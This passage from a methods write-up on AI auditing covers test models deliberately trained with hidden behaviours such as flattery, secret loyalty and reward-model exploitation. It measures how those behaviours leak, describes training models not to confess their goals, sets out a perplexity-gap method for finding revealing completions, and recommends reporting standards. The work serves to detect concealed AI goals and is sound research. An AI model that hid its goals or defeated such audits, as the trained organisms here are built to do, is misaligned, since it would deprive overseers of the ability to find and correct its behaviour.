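When the beliefs were nearly equally strong, grafting avoided most of the damage, so a model can acquire a false belief without losing its other abilities. However, grafting can make a model express some behaviours less strongly. In the Llama versions of the AuditBench models, it cut the expression score from 74.6 to 42.5, although the gap shrank to about two points after the later stage that included demonstrations.

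In one experiment, they trained a raw Qwen model on a mixture of web text and documents about an AI that cares strongly about animals, with equal numbers of tokens of each, and then taught it to chat. It scored 92% on school maths problems. When they trained a comparable chat model on the documents alone, its score fell from 82% to 3%. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the web text, because the first model also had chat training after the documents and showed the behaviour less strongly (46 out of 100, compared with 66).

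Nutter and colleagues also put a fixed marker before every document, as Slocum and colleagues had done. Belief in made-up entities fell from 58.8% to 27.7% in the directly trained models, but the behaviour weakened by about 13 points.

### Training text that appears unprompted

Leakage is easier to measure than damage because the fictional names in the documents have no other source. Arcadia Alignment collected 18,584 completions from the document-trained Qwen models without the system prompt that identifies them as PRISM-4, and 15.2% of the completions mentioned PRISM-4 or Nexus. When the flattery model was asked what had inspired an unnamed book's author, its answer was PRISM-4's habit of combining analysis with personal praise.

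In a sample of 300 such leaks, 41% were unrelated to the prompt, and about half of those also stated the hidden behaviour as an established fact. Multiplying the three rates gives about 3% of all completions. If completions are independent, an auditor who read 50 of them would have about an 80% chance of finding at least one that stated the behaviour in response to an unrelated prompt. This method would not work on a real model with a trait that its training data never described.

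Mixing in web text might have reduced this, as it reduced stray mentions of implanted facts in Slocum and colleagues' experiments. Neither AuditBench nor the Arcadia note includes document-trained models whose training data included web text, so the size of the effect here is unknown.

Training a model not to confess its goal can prevent some of the ways it reveals that goal. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt an Anthropic test model that exploits flaws in the scoring system used to train chat models. The original builders had put a marker before each document to stop the model from revealing its goal when it generated text from an empty prompt, but the new team left it out. Before the final stage of training, the new model often revealed its goal when it wrote the user's messages or continued a third-person text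 about "the assistant".

After that stage, both methods almost never worked, whereas they had revealed relevant information in 1.2% and 11.4% of the original model's samples. Each rate for the new model comes from 100 samples, so even zero successes would be consistent with a true rate of about 3%. The AuditBench models were similarly trained not to confess, yet plain-text completion still exposed most of the document-trained ones, so a model that passes one leakage test may fail another.

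### Ranking completions by surprise

In the discussion under the Arcadia note, a small team of independent researchers described a method, published in May 2026, for looking for leaks without knowing any names in advance. An auditor has the test model complete many openings, then measures how unlikely each completion is under the test model and under a trusted reference model. The auditor reads the completions with the largest gap between the two.

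The measure of surprise is perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per token. A perplexity of 3 means that the model was about as uncertain at each token as if it had been choosing among three equally likely options. One way to define the gap is

gap = ln(perplexity under the reference) − ln(perplexity under the test model),

which is the difference between the two average losses. *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same difference, and also a ratio of the two losses, as baselines for deciding whether a given document was part of a model's finetuning data. That task requires the auditor to have candidate documents already, whereas in the ranking method the test model produces the candidates itself.

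Here is the ranking with four invented completions.

| Completion | Perplexity, reference | Perplexity, test model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report that PRISM-4 flatters its users | 30.0 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| List of part numbers | 148.4 | 121.5 | 0.2 |
| Famous poem | 1.3 | 1.3 | 0.0 |
| Soup recipe | 6.7 | 7.4 | −0.1 |

The report ranks first because finetuning made it far more predictable. Without the reference model, the poem would have ranked first, since any language model has memorized it. The logarithm also matters, because subtracting the raw perplexities gives about 27 for both the report and the part numbers, although only the report became much more predictable.

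The team says that for many public test models, the top 10 or top 100 completions often include some that reveal the behaviour, and that some are exact copies of training examples. An AuditBench auditor with access to the top-ranked completions found the behaviour 73% of the time on average, and almost always in the document-trained models. Demonstration-trained models also leak, since their rate would be at least 46% if the average covers both kinds of model equally.

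The team's summary gives no results for different mixing ratios. Mixing may make leaks rarer, but the ranking can work with only a few. If unrelated data lowered the rate of revealing completions from 3% to 0.1%, a set of 10,000 would still contain about ten, and the ranking could bring them to the top. A low leakage rate in ordinary use is therefore not enough to show that a mixture has made a model safe from this method. A builder would have to run the method at each ratio.

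### What builders should report

Wang and colleagues, who built the biased medical models, reviewed what eleven earlier works on test models had measured. All eleven measured how often the behaviour appears, but only four measured general knowledge, and none fully measured the quality of ordinary conversation.

Even the expression rate can be less reliable than it looks. Kane and colleagues checked 13 demonstration-trained Qwen models from AuditBench before using them. They required each model to show its behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and to exceed the original Qwen's rate by a margin whose 95% confidence interval lay wholly above 20 percentage points. Seven passed and six failed, including the flattery and secret-loyalty models, either because they showed the behaviour too rarely or because the original Qwen showed it nearly as often. An auditor who finds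 nothing in such a model may not have made a mistake. Builders should therefore publish the original model's rate beside the test model's, on prompts not used in training.

People who train test models should also check them for unintended behaviour. After releasing AuditBench, its developers scanned 11,060 audit transcripts and found that in 20.3% of them the test model went on after its own reply to write the user's next message. They traced this to an error in the data for one of the two methods of training against confessions, where on average 11.2% of the training pairs had a user's message in place of the assistant's. They corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated their experiments. In the most affected model, the rate on a set of test prompts fell from 66.3% to 0.6%, and the remaining cases were false alarms. None of the usual measurements of the hidden behaviour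 would have revealed the error.

Measuring a model's general ability takes more than one test. Wang and colleagues retested 80 models from a collection called Pando, which use a hidden rule to decide questions such as whether to buy a car. The models had been trained to give only a one-word answer, and when asked to explain a decision, they might give no reason. They looked harder to audit partly because they could no longer hold a conversation. Tests should cover knowledge, conversation, instruction following and, where the original model has it, reasoning, and the results should always be shown with the original model's scores.

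If finetuning damages a model's ordinary abilities, the builder can sometimes repair it without changing the training data. Wang and colleagues scaled down the weight changes from finetuning. In one of their medical models, keeping 80% of the change restored ordinary abilities and left the bias as strong as before. Keeping 60% or less made the bias too weak.

A leakage test should include samples without the usual system prompt, plain-text continuations and messages written in the user's role. Builders can search these for names and phrases from the training data, then rank them against the original model. The report should give the number of samples, because a test of 100 will usually miss a leak that occurs once in a thousand.

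Readers need to know the count and share of each kind of data in the mixture, in both examples and tokens, and its source, format, amount of duplication and the stage at which it entered training. They also need to know which tokens were used to compute the loss. For the document-trained AuditBench models, this record would include the 40,000 documents, the absence of unrelated text in the first stage, and the 1,000 demonstrations in the second.
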